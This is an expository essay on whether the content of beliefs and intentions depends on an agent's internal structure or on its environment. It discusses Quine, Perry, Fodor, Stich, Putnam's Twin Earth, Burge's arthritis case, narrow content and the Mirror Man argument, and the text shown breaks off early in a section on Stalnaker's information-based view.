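# How belief and intention content depends on an agent's environment as well as its internal structure

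## What it means for a belief or an intention to be about something

The content of a belief is what it represents as being so, and the content of an intention is what the agent means to bring about. Philosophers, logicians and researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about what gives these mental states their content, but it seems to depend partly on what is inside the agent and partly on what is outside. Suppose that Ann stands at a well in one village and Beth at a similar well in another. Each drops a stone, hears no splash and thinks "this well is dry". Even if the two women were physically identical, Ann's belief would be about her well and Beth's about hers. If Ann's well is dry but Beth's stone landed on a ledge above deep water, Ann's belief is true and Beth's is false.

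There is a long-running dispute about how much of a state's content depends on the agent's surroundings in this way. The answer affects how a logician should write down what an agent believes, and what an engineer must set up for a robot besides its program.

### Attitudes and their conditions

Philosophers call believing, intending, hoping, fearing, wishing and suspecting *propositional attitudes*, a term usually credited to Bertrand Russell. In "Galileo believes that the earth moves", the verb gives the type of mental state and the words after "that" give its content. On most accounts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental*, this content is a proposition. Such a sentence is an *ascription*, a statement that an agent believes or intends something. People routinely use ascriptions to predict what others will do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional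 Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she is going to tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will expect him to stay away.

Beliefs and intentions differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If Ann believes that the well is dry and then sees water in it, she ought to change her mind. If she intends to have a full bucket and sees that it is empty, she ought to fill it. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*, and it gives each state its own standard of success. A belief has a *truth condition*, which is how the world must be for the belief to be true. An intention has a *fulfilment condition*, which is how the world must come to be for the agent to have done what she intended.

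Treating beliefs and intentions so much alike is a simplification. In *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, a report for the US Air Force on rational action, Moore and Israel (1986) remark that the proper object of an intention is a type of act, such as taking a walk, and not a proposition. They set the point aside for simplicity. It matters little here, since Ann's intention to draw water can be treated as an intention that Ann draw water.

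What a belief is about also differs from what the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Propositions* points out that a person who believes that Ford pardoned Nixon has a belief about Ford and Nixon, but she believes the proposition that Ford pardoned Nixon. Ford and Nixon are the *referents* of parts of her belief. A referent can be a person, place, kind of thing or condition in the world.

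Many theorists state truth and fulfilment conditions in terms of *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of them. On the simplest version of the approach, the content of Ann's belief is the set of all worlds in which her well is dry, and the belief is true if the actual world is in the set. Intentions need time as well, because they concern what has yet to happen. Singh and Asher (1993), in *A logic of intentions and beliefs*, therefore work with scenarios, each of which is an entire course of events running on from some moment. In outline, their definitions are:

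- content of "x believes p" = the set of scenarios at whose starting point p is true
- content of "x intends p" = the set of scenarios that lead to the fulfilment of p

If Ann intends to draw water, the content of her intention is the set of scenarios in which she draws some. The content of a belief is also a set of scenarios.

The simplest version of the view that propositions are sets of possible worlds gives every truth of arithmetic the same content, because each is true in every possible world. Yet a child can believe that 7 + 5 = 12 and doubt another truth of arithmetic. For this and other reasons, some philosophers give propositions an internal structure, built from individuals and properties or from ways of thinking about them. On all of these accounts, a proposition determines a truth condition.

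### Believing something of someone in particular

Ann's belief is about one particular well. She might instead have looked at the withered fields and concluded that some well in the village was dry, without having a particular one in mind. A belief about a particular individual has *singular* content, while a belief that something or other fits a description has *general* content.

The modern discussion of this contrast starts from Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. Quine noticed that "I want a sloop" has two readings. The speaker may have a certain boat in view, or may want only what Quine called "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has the same two readings, and logical notation separates them by the place of the quantifier "∃x", which reads "there is an x such that":

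- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

On the upper reading, Ralph believes that there are spies, as most people do. On the lower reading, he suspects a particular person of being a spy. These beliefs have different truth conditions. The general belief is true in every world that contains at least one spy, whereas a singular belief about a given suspect is true only in worlds where that person is a spy. Expectations can differ in the same way. For the philosopher David Lewis, expecting Bruce the cat to turn up and expecting some cat or other to turn up are attitudes to different propositions.

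A belief can involve a description that fits exactly one person without being a singular belief about that person. Michael Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, imagines that Sally has purely general reasons to think that there is exactly one person at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. The person is Bill. Brenda has been watching Bill from her hotel room and has seen how much he is enjoying himself. Both women believe that the person at Disneyland is happy, but only Brenda seems to believe it *of Bill*. Sally's state of mind would have been the same if another happy visitor had been there instead. Some philosophers hold that any description that fits someone is enough for a belief about that person. Nelson objects that this view is hard to reconcile with the clear difference between the two women's states, and the objection is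 a good one. By that standard, anyone who believes that the shortest spy is a spy has a belief about a particular person, even with no idea who that person is.

Identifying the individual that a singular belief is about does not settle how the believer thinks of that individual. In Quine's best-known example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving oddly and suspects that he is a spy. Ralph has also heard of a grey-haired man who is respected in the community, has seen him once at the beach, and is sure that he is not a spy. Both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe Ortcutt to be a spy? Quine proposes a form of ascription that relates Ralph, Ortcutt, and the attribute of being a spy. Such an ascription is true or false of Ortcutt whatever name or description one uses for him. By this standard, Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy and also believes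 of Ortcutt that he is not. Quine denies that Ralph thereby contradicts himself, since Ralph never combines the two beliefs. But the ascription leaves out how Ralph thinks of Ortcutt, which affects what Ralph will do. To predict whether he will telephone the police when he next sees Ortcutt, one needs to know whether Ortcutt will be wearing the hat.

### What makes an ascription true, and what explains behaviour

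Ralph's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is what makes it true that an agent believes or intends a certain thing, and the other is what in the agent explains the agent's behaviour. The word "belief" adds to the confusion because it can refer either to what someone believes or to the state of believing it. The philosopher Curtis Brown gives the example of believing, as he writes, that it is sunny outside. The thing he believes, that it is sunny, is true, while his state of believing it helped him decide to leave his coat at home.

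An example from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* shows that the two questions can have different answers. Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and Perry finally realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch. Sider observes in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that something in Perry's beliefs must have changed at that moment, because he stopped following the trail.

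Perry's original belief could have been merely general, that whoever has the torn sack is making a mess. Suppose instead that he sees a man with a leaking sack in a mirror at the end of the aisle, doesn't recognise himself, and thinks "that man is making a mess". This is a singular belief about Perry. A moment later he thinks "I am making a mess". Both beliefs attribute the same property to the same man, and they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. At either time, an onlooker could truly report that Perry believes of Perry that he is making a mess. Yet Perry keeps going round the counter when he thinks "that man is making a mess", and stops to fix the sack only when he thinks "I am making a mess".

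Beliefs about different people can also lead to the same action. A woman in another supermarket notices sugar on her own shoes and thinks "I am making a mess". Her belief is about her and Perry's is about him, so one could be true while the other is false. Yet both shoppers stop and look in their carts. The referent affects whether the belief is true, but what the agent does depends on how the agent represents that referent.

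Moore and Israel give another example, in an appendix that Israel wrote. It concerns all the people who have David Israel's interests at heart and who believe that he is in room EK268 at his institute at 1:45 on a certain afternoon, and that a bomb will go off there at 1:50. No single action is right for all of them. A colleague across the corridor can shout, a friend in another city can only telephone, and a colleague who has lost track of the time may not see that there is any hurry. Their actions depend on how each of them is placed in relation to the room and the time, which the content they share does not determine.

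A follower of Gottlob Frege would dispute that the onlooker's report captures what Perry believes. Frege held that such a report concerns how the agent thinks of a thing as well as the thing itself. The usual example, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, is Lois Lane, who admires Superman and works beside Clark Kent without knowing that they are the same man. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" seems true, and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false, although both names refer to the same man. If ways of thinking are part of content, then the content of Perry's belief did change in the supermarket, and the answers to the two questions differ less.

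Other ascriptions don't specify how the agent thinks of the person or thing the belief is about. Suppose that Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics". His word "I" reveals nothing about how Alice thinks of him. She may know him by name, by sight or as the author of a paper, and his report can be true in any of these cases. Frege's followers can reply that Alice must think of Smith in some suitably related way, but they must then explain which ways are suitable. Ordinary ascriptions evidently vary in how much they convey about the agent's point of view. A true ascription is therefore an uncertain guide to what the agent will do unless we also know how the agent represents the things in question.

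### Internal structure, anchors and three views of content

An agent's *internal structure* consists of the parts of its state and how they combine, described without mentioning anything outside the agent. Ann and Beth have the same internal structure, although they are at different wells. Most philosophers of mind accept that believing something typically involves having a representation of it in the head, and that representation is part of the agent's internal structure. This leaves open what gives the representation its content.

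An *anchor* is a link from a part of an agent's internal state to a referent in the world. One anchor links the "this well" part of Ann's thought to the well in front of her, and another links the matching part of Beth's thought to a different well. The term is unrelated to anchoring bias in psychology.

The truth condition of a sentence can depend on who says it, to whom and when, as well as on its words. When David Israel tells Bob Moore "I am taller than you" in May 1986, his statement is true if Israel is then taller than Moore. Had Ronald Reagan said the same words to Barry Goldwater twenty years earlier, the truth of his statement would have depended on their heights then. Different words can also have the same truth condition. A bystander who looks at Israel and then at Moore while saying "he's taller than he is" makes the same claim Israel did. In *Beliefs and Their Objects* (1982),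 a Princeton dissertation, Brown argued that something similar holds of minds: a believer's intrinsic states do not by themselves determine which propositions the person believes.

Whether Brown was right about this is part of what divides the three main views:

- **Structure alone.** An agent's internal structure fixes the content of its beliefs and intentions, so that agents who are internally alike share that content (philosophers call it *narrow* content) wherever they happen to be.
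- **Environmental information alone.** The information that an agent's states carry about its surroundings fixes their content, however those states are built inside.
- **Structure and anchors together.** Internal structure settles how the parts of a belief or intention combine, external anchors settle which things in the world the parts are about, and content depends on both.

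## The view that internal structure is enough

Those who think that internal structure fixes content start from the point that a person's surroundings can affect what she does only by first affecting her, through her senses or in some other way. Suppose Ann and Beth are physically alike, and each decides that her well is dry and goes home with an empty bucket. Whatever makes Ann turn back makes Beth turn back as well. To explain why they do the same thing, a scientist would look for the state they share, and it is natural to call that state their belief.

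### Explaining behaviour from the inside

Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, calls this idea the *principle of psychological autonomy*. Under the principle, a theory that explains behaviour may use only the properties that a person would share with an atom-for-atom copy. Philosophers say that these properties *supervene* on the person's current internal physical state, which means that two people cannot differ in these properties without also differing in that state.

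The word "current" excludes a person's history. Someone who watched the Watergate hearings on television may remember them, but a copy of that person who came into existence years later only seems to remember them. Stich thinks that a theory of behaviour can ignore this difference, because it doesn't affect what either of them does. The theory can ignore knowledge for a similar reason. Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, and he does so because he believes it. If the person who told him had only been guessing, Jones would not have known it, but he would still have written the same answer.

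The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more specific reason for focusing on internal structure in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland included in *Mind Design*. Fodor holds that a belief is a relation between a person and a mental representation, and that thinking is a series of operations on such representations. A computer operates on symbols according to their shape, regardless of what they refer to or whether they are true. If the mind works the same way, only the form of a representation can affect what happens next. Fodor calls this the *formality condition*. So two of a person's beliefs can differ in content only if their representations differ in form.

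If the mind is a machine with a memory tape, for example, and the senses write entries on the tape, the machine will process an entry in the same way whether a working eye or a deceiving demon wrote it. Fodor borrows the term *methodological solipsism* for a psychology that respects this limit. Unlike solipsists, who think that nothing exists outside their own minds, methodological solipsists believe in the outside world but leave it out when they classify mental states.

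Fodor's example is a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1971. It took requests to arrange blocks that did not exist, answered questions about where they were and where they had been, and discussed its plans in something close to English. Winograd had set up the machine's memory to hold the data it would have held if the blocks had been real. In Fodor's words, the program is "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". All its beliefs are false, but this doesn't affect how it runs.

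The formality condition also fits the way people ordinarily explain one another's actions. As with Ralph and Ortcutt, what someone does depends on how he thinks of the other person. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and courts her, but he is horrified when he comes to think of her as his mother. Both ways of thinking refer to the same woman, so the referent can't explain the difference in what he does. Fodor proposes that the difference comes from the form of the representation.

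Fodor also sketches an argument that an agent can act on the truth only through what it believes to be true. He considers two rules: "if it is raining, take shelter" and "if you believe that it is raining, take shelter". Someone who wrongly believes that it is raining and takes shelter obeys only the second rule. But the only way to try to follow the first rule is to do what the second requires. Fodor likens telling someone to go by the facts, whatever they believe, to advising them to buy low and sell high.

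One objection is that behaviour itself involves the environment. Ann draws water from her well and Beth from hers, so perhaps they don't do the same thing. Fodor replies that no theory explains an act under every true description. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, she is insulting the man she will marry, but a psychologist should expect to explain only the rudeness. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that there are descriptions of behaviour that don't depend on the surroundings and under which behaviour follows regular patterns.

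Fodor accepts that thoughts refer to things. A person who thinks that the pitcher Robin Roberts won 28 games is thinking about Roberts, presumably because of how the two are placed in the world. In principle, a second branch of psychology could study these links, but Fodor doubts that anyone will ever produce it. It would need laws connecting thoughts with things, and those laws would need scientific descriptions of the things. A psychologist who wanted a law about thoughts of salt would have to describe salt as sodium chloride, which means waiting for chemists to discover what salt is. A theory covering thoughts in general would have to wait for all the other sciences.

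This is the weakest part of the case, because people could tell which thoughts were about salt long before they knew its chemistry, and they can study a causal link before anyone can state it as a strict law. But the formality condition doesn't depend on this argument. Someone could accept that the mind operates only on the form of its representations and still investigate what connects those representations to the world.

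### Beliefs and intentions as stored sentences

If beliefs are relations to representations, the representations might be sentences. Stich (1983), in the chapter *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, illustrates this by imagining a tiny screen inside the head, covered in English sentences. If the screen displayed the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, no one would take the sentences for the person's beliefs. The sentences would have to match what the person believed, and "there is an elephant in front of me" would have to appear when an elephant did and vanish when it left. They would also need the right effects. Suppose the screen displays "all Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and the person concludes that Sven loves pasta. If covering the line about Sven's nationality prevented that conclusion, the line would be functioning as a belief. Defenders of the theory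 expect the brain to store sentences in a neural code instead of on a screen, much as a cassette tape stores speech that nobody can detect by looking at it.

Researchers in artificial intelligence used sentences to get around a problem in the logic of belief. In a standard possible-worlds logic, an agent believes *p* when *p* is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. If *p* entails *q*, then *q* is also true in all of those worlds, so the agent believes *q* too. The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property called *logical omniscience*. No person or robot has this property, which would require anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic to believe all the theorems that follow from them.

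Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, represents a robot as having an initial set of beliefs in some internal language and a process that deduces some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. The agent is then a pair (*B*, *R*), where *B* is the set of sentences it starts with and *R* is its set of inference rules:

- the agent believes φ if and only if the rules in *R* yield φ from the sentences in *B*

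Suppose a robot at Ann's well has stored the sentences "if there is water in the well, there is a splash" and "there is no splash". Its only rule lets it infer "*q*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*". The stored sentences entail that there is no water in the well, but the robot doesn't believe this because its rule doesn't apply to them. If an engineer adds a rule for inferring "not *p*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*", the robot will believe that there is no water. In a standard possible-worlds logic, the robot would have this belief even without the new rule. A designer can represent agents with different reasoning abilities by changing their rules.

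Konolige and Pollack (1993) took a similar approach to intention in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*. Their model of an agent's state includes a collection of particular intentions, and the agent intends something only if it is the aim of one of them. This keeps expected side effects from counting as intended. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend to be hurt, so the collection includes having the tooth filled but not being in pain. If she intended whatever is true in all the courses of events she has chosen to bring about, she would also intend the pain, because she expects it in every one. The model can also record that one intention serves another, as when she intends to telephone the dentist in order to have the tooth filled.

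These theories describe how agents reason and plan much more realistically than the logics they replaced, but they explain less about what the stored items refer to. Two robots at different wells could both store the string "the well is dry", and nothing in the string determines which well each robot's belief is about. Singh and Asher complained that such theories attach labels to an agent's internal states ad hoc.

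Two agents' mental sentences could count as the same because they have the same causes and effects within each agent, or because they have the same content. In the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich thinks that ordinary ascriptions classify beliefs by their content. On his account, someone who says "Maggie believes that there are no pandas in Tibet" is saying that Maggie's state has the same content as the belief that would normally lie behind the speaker's own assertion "there are no pandas in Tibet". If content depends on surroundings, then by this standard two agents could have the same sentence in their heads but different beliefs.

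### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

The best-known argument that content does depend on surroundings is a thought experiment Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is a distant planet just like Earth, except that its rivers and lakes contain a compound Putnam abbreviates to XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lived on Earth at that time, and an exact duplicate of him lived on Twin Earth.

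Putnam holds fixed everything inside the two men, including their feelings and inner speech, and varies only the liquid around them. If Oscar explained the word "water" by pointing at a lake, he would mean whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in that lake. XYZ is not the same liquid, although Oscar had no means of discovering this. Putnam concludes that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ, so a speaker's internal state does not by itself determine what the speaker's words refer to. The two men can't actually be identical inside, since human bodies consist largely of water. Putnam makes the same point without this problem in another version, where saucepans are made of aluminium on Earth and of molybdenum on Twin Earth.

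The argument carries over from words to beliefs, as one of Stich's examples shows. In 1700 a trustworthy person tells a man on Earth that lizards dissolve in water, and he believes it. His duplicate on Twin Earth hears and believes the same story. No lizard dissolves in H₂O, but some on Twin Earth dissolve in XYZ, so the belief on Earth is false and the one on Twin Earth is true. Stich assumes that a true belief and a false one can't be the same belief, so the two men have different beliefs although they are alike inside.

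The argument doesn't depend on strange liquids. In another of Stich's cases, someone freezes him this afternoon, takes him to Iceland and thaws him a century or two later in exactly the same state. He still believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. Both beliefs were true before he was frozen and are now false. An atom-for-atom copy of Stich would also believe that he had once tasted a 1962 Chateau d'Yquem, although the copy had never drunk any wine. By the autonomy principle, then, none of these beliefs can explain what anyone does.

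Stich admits that the assumption about truth needs defending. If Jones and Smith each believe "I will win the next presidential election," intuition doesn't settle whether they have the same belief. He defends the assumption for theories on which a belief is a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. On such a theory, two people in the same world who have the same belief must both be right or both be wrong.

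In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the challenge from the natural environment to the social one. His thought experiment begins with a man who has many beliefs about arthritis, most of them true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls him Bert. Bert comes to believe that he has arthritis in his thigh and says so to his doctor, who tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines a community in which Bert's body and personal history are the same, but doctors and other speakers apply the word "arthritis" to a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge says that Bert has no beliefs about arthritis in this community, because nobody around him has a word for it. Bert believes instead that he has an ailment of the wider kind, and his belief is true.

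In Burge's story, even the physical objects Bert has dealt with stay the same. Only other people's use of a word changes, yet what Bert believes changes with it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge's conclusion applies to intentions too. Suppose Bert intends to get rid of his arthritis. In the actual community, he succeeds once his joints are healthy, whatever happens to his thigh. In the imagined community, his thigh has to recover as well.

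Bert's response to his doctor suggests that he meant by "arthritis" what other people mean by it. In the version of the story in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, he accepts the correction, gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh. This doesn't fit the reply that he merely misunderstood a word and has his own idea of arthritis in both situations. If he had been using a private idea of arthritis that covered thighs, he would have had no mistake to give up.

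In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey denies that Burge's case shows that the truth of every belief ascription depends on the believer's social surroundings, or that all general terms behave as Putnam thinks "water" does. But a single persuasive example does show that some ascriptions depend on the environment, which is enough to refute the claim that internal structure fixes everything that ordinary ascriptions report.

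Twin Earth doesn't refute Fodor, who had already discussed it in 1980. He takes no firm view on whether XYZ is a second kind of water, but he points out that it is useful to sort beliefs both by their form and by what they are about. Suppose Misha and Sam each think "I'm ill", and only Misha is right. If we sort beliefs by form, the two men have the same belief, even though only Misha's is true. If we sort them by what they are about, the men have different beliefs, so we can't use a shared belief to explain why both go to bed. Fodor recommends using both methods. Defenders of the internal view, or *internalists*, still have to show that what the two men share when we sort by form is a kind of content.

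### Two accounts of what duplicates share

Fodor later proposed, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), that the narrow content of a thought is a function from environments to wide contents. For "water" thoughts, the function gives a content about H₂O on Earth and a content about XYZ on Twin Earth. Oscar and his twin share this function, but their thoughts have different wide contents because they live in different environments.

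The other account is *two-dimensional*, and its best-known defender is the philosopher David Chalmers. In the simplest version that Jerzak (2020) describes in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, a narrow content is a function from *centred worlds*, which are pairs of a world and an agent, to truth values. Oscar's thought that there is water in front of him is true for an agent in a world if that agent is looking at the stuff that plays the role of water in the agent's surroundings. His twin's thought has the same truth condition.

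A small table helps show how the two accounts are related, using the thought "the lakes are full of water". Each row is a planet where the thinker lives and learned the word "water", and each column is a way the lakes might be.

| Thinker's home | Lakes full of H₂O | Lakes full of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | true | false |
| Twin Earth | false | true |

Each row of the table is a wide content. The upper row is the content of Oscar's thought, and the lower row is the content of his twin's. For Fodor, narrow content is the rule that assigns a row to each thinker's home. On the two-dimensional account, it is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which pairs each home with the liquid that fills the lakes there. Both entries on the diagonal are "true", so the shared thought is true for Oscar on Earth and for his twin on Twin Earth. The belief about lizards is false for the man on Earth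 and true for his duplicate, although the function is the same for both. A defender of this account therefore rejects Stich's assumption that people who share a belief must both be right or both be wrong.

Fodor's version is hard to accept as an account of content. Without an environment, the function doesn't represent the world as being any particular way. Stich had raised this worry in general terms in 1978. He granted that ordinary beliefs might depend on both internal properties and relations to outside things, but he saw no reason to call the internal properties beliefs if they have no truth value, refer to nothing and represent nothing. Functions like Fodor's are also too easy to construct. Whether Ann is the tallest woman in her village depends on her height and on her neighbours. Her height therefore fixes a function from villages to answers, but nobody would say that Ann has a narrow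 form of being the tallest.

The two-dimensional version does better here, because its contents do impose a condition on the world. Oscar's thought requires that the lakes around him hold the stuff that plays the role of water there. That role is hard to specify. If Burge is right, even a description such as "a clear liquid that people drink and that falls as rain" could depend on how a community uses words such as "liquid" and "rain". Putnam's example of elms and beeches raises another problem. He could not tell the trees apart, and said that his concept of an elm was just like his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. A two-dimensionalist can answer that he thought of elms as the trees that experts around him called "elms". Bert's arthritis would then be whatever doctors around him call "arthritis". This gives the right referents, but it makes thoughts about trees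 and diseases partly about other people's words. Chalmers can avoid some of these problems by denying that the function has to match any description the thinker could give.

### Mirror Man

In *Narrow Content* (2018), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne attack both the idea of narrow content and its usual defences. They begin by warning that the definition is easy to satisfy. Bourget and Mendelovici explain in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (2021) that one could assign the content "2 + 2 = 4" to every thought anyone has ever had. Internal duplicates would then share all their contents, but the assignment would be useless. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore ask whether any narrow assignment meets a further condition that makes it interesting. The most important condition is that a thought's content should give the thought its correct truth value in the circumstances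 in which it occurs.

Their central example is Mirror Man, whose left and right halves are perfect reflections of each other. Each time he has a thought with one half, he has a matching thought with the other. On his right he sees the philosopher Kit Fine and judges him to be human. On his left he sees a perfect wax copy of Fine and judges that to be human too. The argument goes as follows:

1. The two thoughts are related in exactly the same way to the man's internal qualities, so on any narrow assignment they have the same content.
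2. They occur in the same world, in the same man and at the same time.
3. A two-dimensional content has only one truth value for a given world, agent and time.
4. The two thoughts must therefore both be true or both be false.
5. But the thought about Fine is true and the thought about the wax copy is false.

Two-dimensionalists can respond to Twin Earth by letting a thought's truth depend on the agent, because Oscar and his twin are different agents. This response fails for Mirror Man, in which one agent has both thoughts. An internalist could let truth depend on a further factor, but Jerzak reports that for each factor, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne devise a new version of the story in which the two thoughts share that factor too. They call this the *parameter proliferation argument*.

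Jerzak asks whether Mirror Man is one agent, since the case only stipulates that he is and that a separate thought occurs in each half of him. If each half perceives and judges independently, he looks more like a pair of conjoined twins, and a two-dimensionalist can treat the halves as different agents. If he is a single agent, it isn't obvious that he has two beliefs in different parts of his head. Robert Stalnaker argued that we can't pick out a belief apart from its content and then ask what content it has. Stalnaker held that we attribute beliefs to a whole agent to explain and predict what it does. Anyone who shares that view can refuse to assign contents to Mirror Man's two halves separately.

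Fodor and others who believe in mental sentences cannot give this reply, because they think a belief is a particular item in the head. They could say instead that the two thoughts differ because one is on the left and the other is on the right. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have to deny that this difference is internal, and they say that a left glove and a right glove could be exact duplicates in themselves. Jerzak responds that oranges and lemons both contain a molecule called limonene, in mirror-image forms, and reports that this accounts for their difference in taste. If the fruits were otherwise identical, then by Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's standard, being a lemon would not be an internal property of a lemon. If thoughts depend on their surroundings only in this sense, internalists have to give up very little.

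Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne mostly require narrow content to depend on "qualitative" facts about an agent's inner state. These are general features, such as having a neuron that fires in a certain pattern, and they exclude particular facts, such as the firing of this very neuron. Bourget and Mendelovici also argue that internalists have no special reason to accept this restriction, because they claim that content depends on what is inside the agent, and a particular neuron is inside the agent. Chalmers had already said in a 2018 review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's book that whether content depends only on qualitative facts is a separate question from whether it depends only on internal ones. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne do consider a version of internalism without the restriction, but they don't regard it as genuine internalism.

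Bourget and Mendelovici's more basic complaint is that the formal framework leaves out representation. A content assignment can pair a thought with anything that has truth conditions, whether or not the thought represents it. Internalists claim that an agent's internal state determines which contents the agent's thoughts represent, and Bourget and Mendelovici argue that none of the conditions in the book captures this claim. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also finds the framework unsuitable, but he thinks the case against internalism is stronger within a more traditional one.

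Other philosophers have tried to block particular steps. *Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation* (2022) defends the internalist who rejects step 5 and says that the two thoughts don't differ in truth value. This is hard to accept, since one thought is about a man and the other is about a piece of wax. Sawyer, in *The nature of content*, argues that cases involving words like "this" and "I" can't show anything very interesting about mental states. Paul Pietroski suggested giving up the idea that a content determines what a thought is true of in given circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne answer in *Reply to Pietroski* (2021) that Mirror Man is still a counterexample.

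The argument is most convincing for thoughts such as "that is human". The truth of such a thought depends on which object the thinker is looking at, and a description of the thinker's internal qualities, together with the world, agent and time, may not pick that object out. An internalist can accept that narrow content doesn't determine truth in these cases, but will then need something outside the agent to supply the object. The argument is weaker against the claim that duplicates share something that explains what they do. Jerzak notes that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne mostly pass over using content to explain behavior, although this use is what first made the internal view attractive.

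### Knowing one's own thoughts after a move

Internalists also appeal to the way people know what they are thinking. Oscar can tell that he is thinking about water without doing any chemistry. If the content of his thought depends on the chemical make-up of the liquid in the lakes, it is unclear how he can know what he is thinking without examining that liquid.

Philosophers usually press this objection by imagining that someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. He wakes up, notices nothing and goes on talking about "water". At first his thoughts are still about H₂O, because that is the liquid with which he learned the word. After he has spent years drinking XYZ and talking to people who refer to it, most *externalists*, who hold that content depends on surroundings, would say that his "water" thoughts are now about XYZ, even though he never felt any change. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*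 (1989), the philosopher Paul Boghossian used such cases to argue that externalism is hard to reconcile with ordinary self-knowledge. To know that he is thinking about H₂O rather than XYZ, Oscar would seem to need a way to rule out the alternative, and he can't do that by looking inward.

Burge (1988) answered the objection in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge*. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", the thought that water is wet is part of his thought about himself, not a separate thought that he examines and then forms an opinion about. Whatever gives "water" its content in one therefore gives it the same content in the other. On Earth both concern H₂O, and after his years on Twin Earth both concern XYZ. So his judgement about what he is thinking is true wherever he lives, and he doesn't need to compare the two liquids to get it right.

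The reply works for a person's current thoughts, but doesn't obviously extend to past ones. Suppose Oscar learns years later that someone has moved him between planets at least once, but not when. He can't say whether he was thinking about H₂O or XYZ on a certain afternoon. Boghossian argued that if Oscar has forgotten nothing and still doesn't know, then he didn't know on that afternoon either. Externalists have questioned whether this follows, because Oscar may now use a concept of XYZ when he tries to recall the earlier thought, and so fail to recover what he once knew even though his memory is working normally. Others say that people need to rule out only the possibilities that are likely in their circumstances. Since almost nobody travels between planets overnight, the story threatens almost no one's knowledge of their past thoughts, though it does threaten Oscar's because he really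 has moved.

McKinsey (1991) raised a different difficulty in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*. If Oscar can know by reflection alone that he is thinking about water, and can also know by philosophical reasoning that nobody could think about water unless there was some, then he could prove that water exists without observing anything. An externalist has to give up one of these claims or explain why Oscar can't combine them. The second is easier to give up. A chemist in a world without water might work out how hydrogen and oxygen would combine and think about water on that basis. Externalists can say that content depends on surroundings without claiming that philosophers can work out the details of this dependence by reasoning alone.

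Oscar's reasoning is harder to defend. Suppose that, after his years on Twin Earth, he remembers falling into a lake as a boy and thinks "that lake was full of water". He looks at the pond outside his window, thinks "this pond is full of water", and concludes that both contained the same liquid. If his memory is still about H₂O and his perception is about XYZ, he has made a logical mistake, because "water" refers to a different liquid in each premise. Yet he has been as careful as anyone could be. Under Fodor's formality condition, he makes the mistake because the same symbol occurs in both premises, and a process that responds only to form will treat them as if they were about the same liquid.

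## The view that information about the environment is enough

Oscar makes his mistake because he goes on using one symbol while the liquid it refers to changes. Some philosophers and engineers start from how an agent's states vary with the world rather than from symbols, and they ignore the internal make-up of those states. The rings of a tree indicate its age because, in ordinary conditions, a tree has fifty rings only if it is fifty years old, even though the wood contains no sentence about age. In the same way, Ann's state is about her well because it depends on that well. If the well had contained water, she would have heard a splash and would not now think it is dry. Beth's state would ordinarily depend on a different well, so the two women can believe different things although they are alike inside.

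### Belief as what a state indicates

Robert Stalnaker developed this idea into a theory of belief. In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (1990), he says that an agent's state carries the information that P if the fact that P caused the agent to be in that state, and the agent would not have been in it otherwise. Because information in this sense is always true but beliefs can be false, he says that a state *represents* the world as being such that P if it would carry the information that P under normal conditions. These conditions concern both the surroundings and the agent's own workings. In Ann's case, they might include a clear shaft for the stone to fall down and good hearing.

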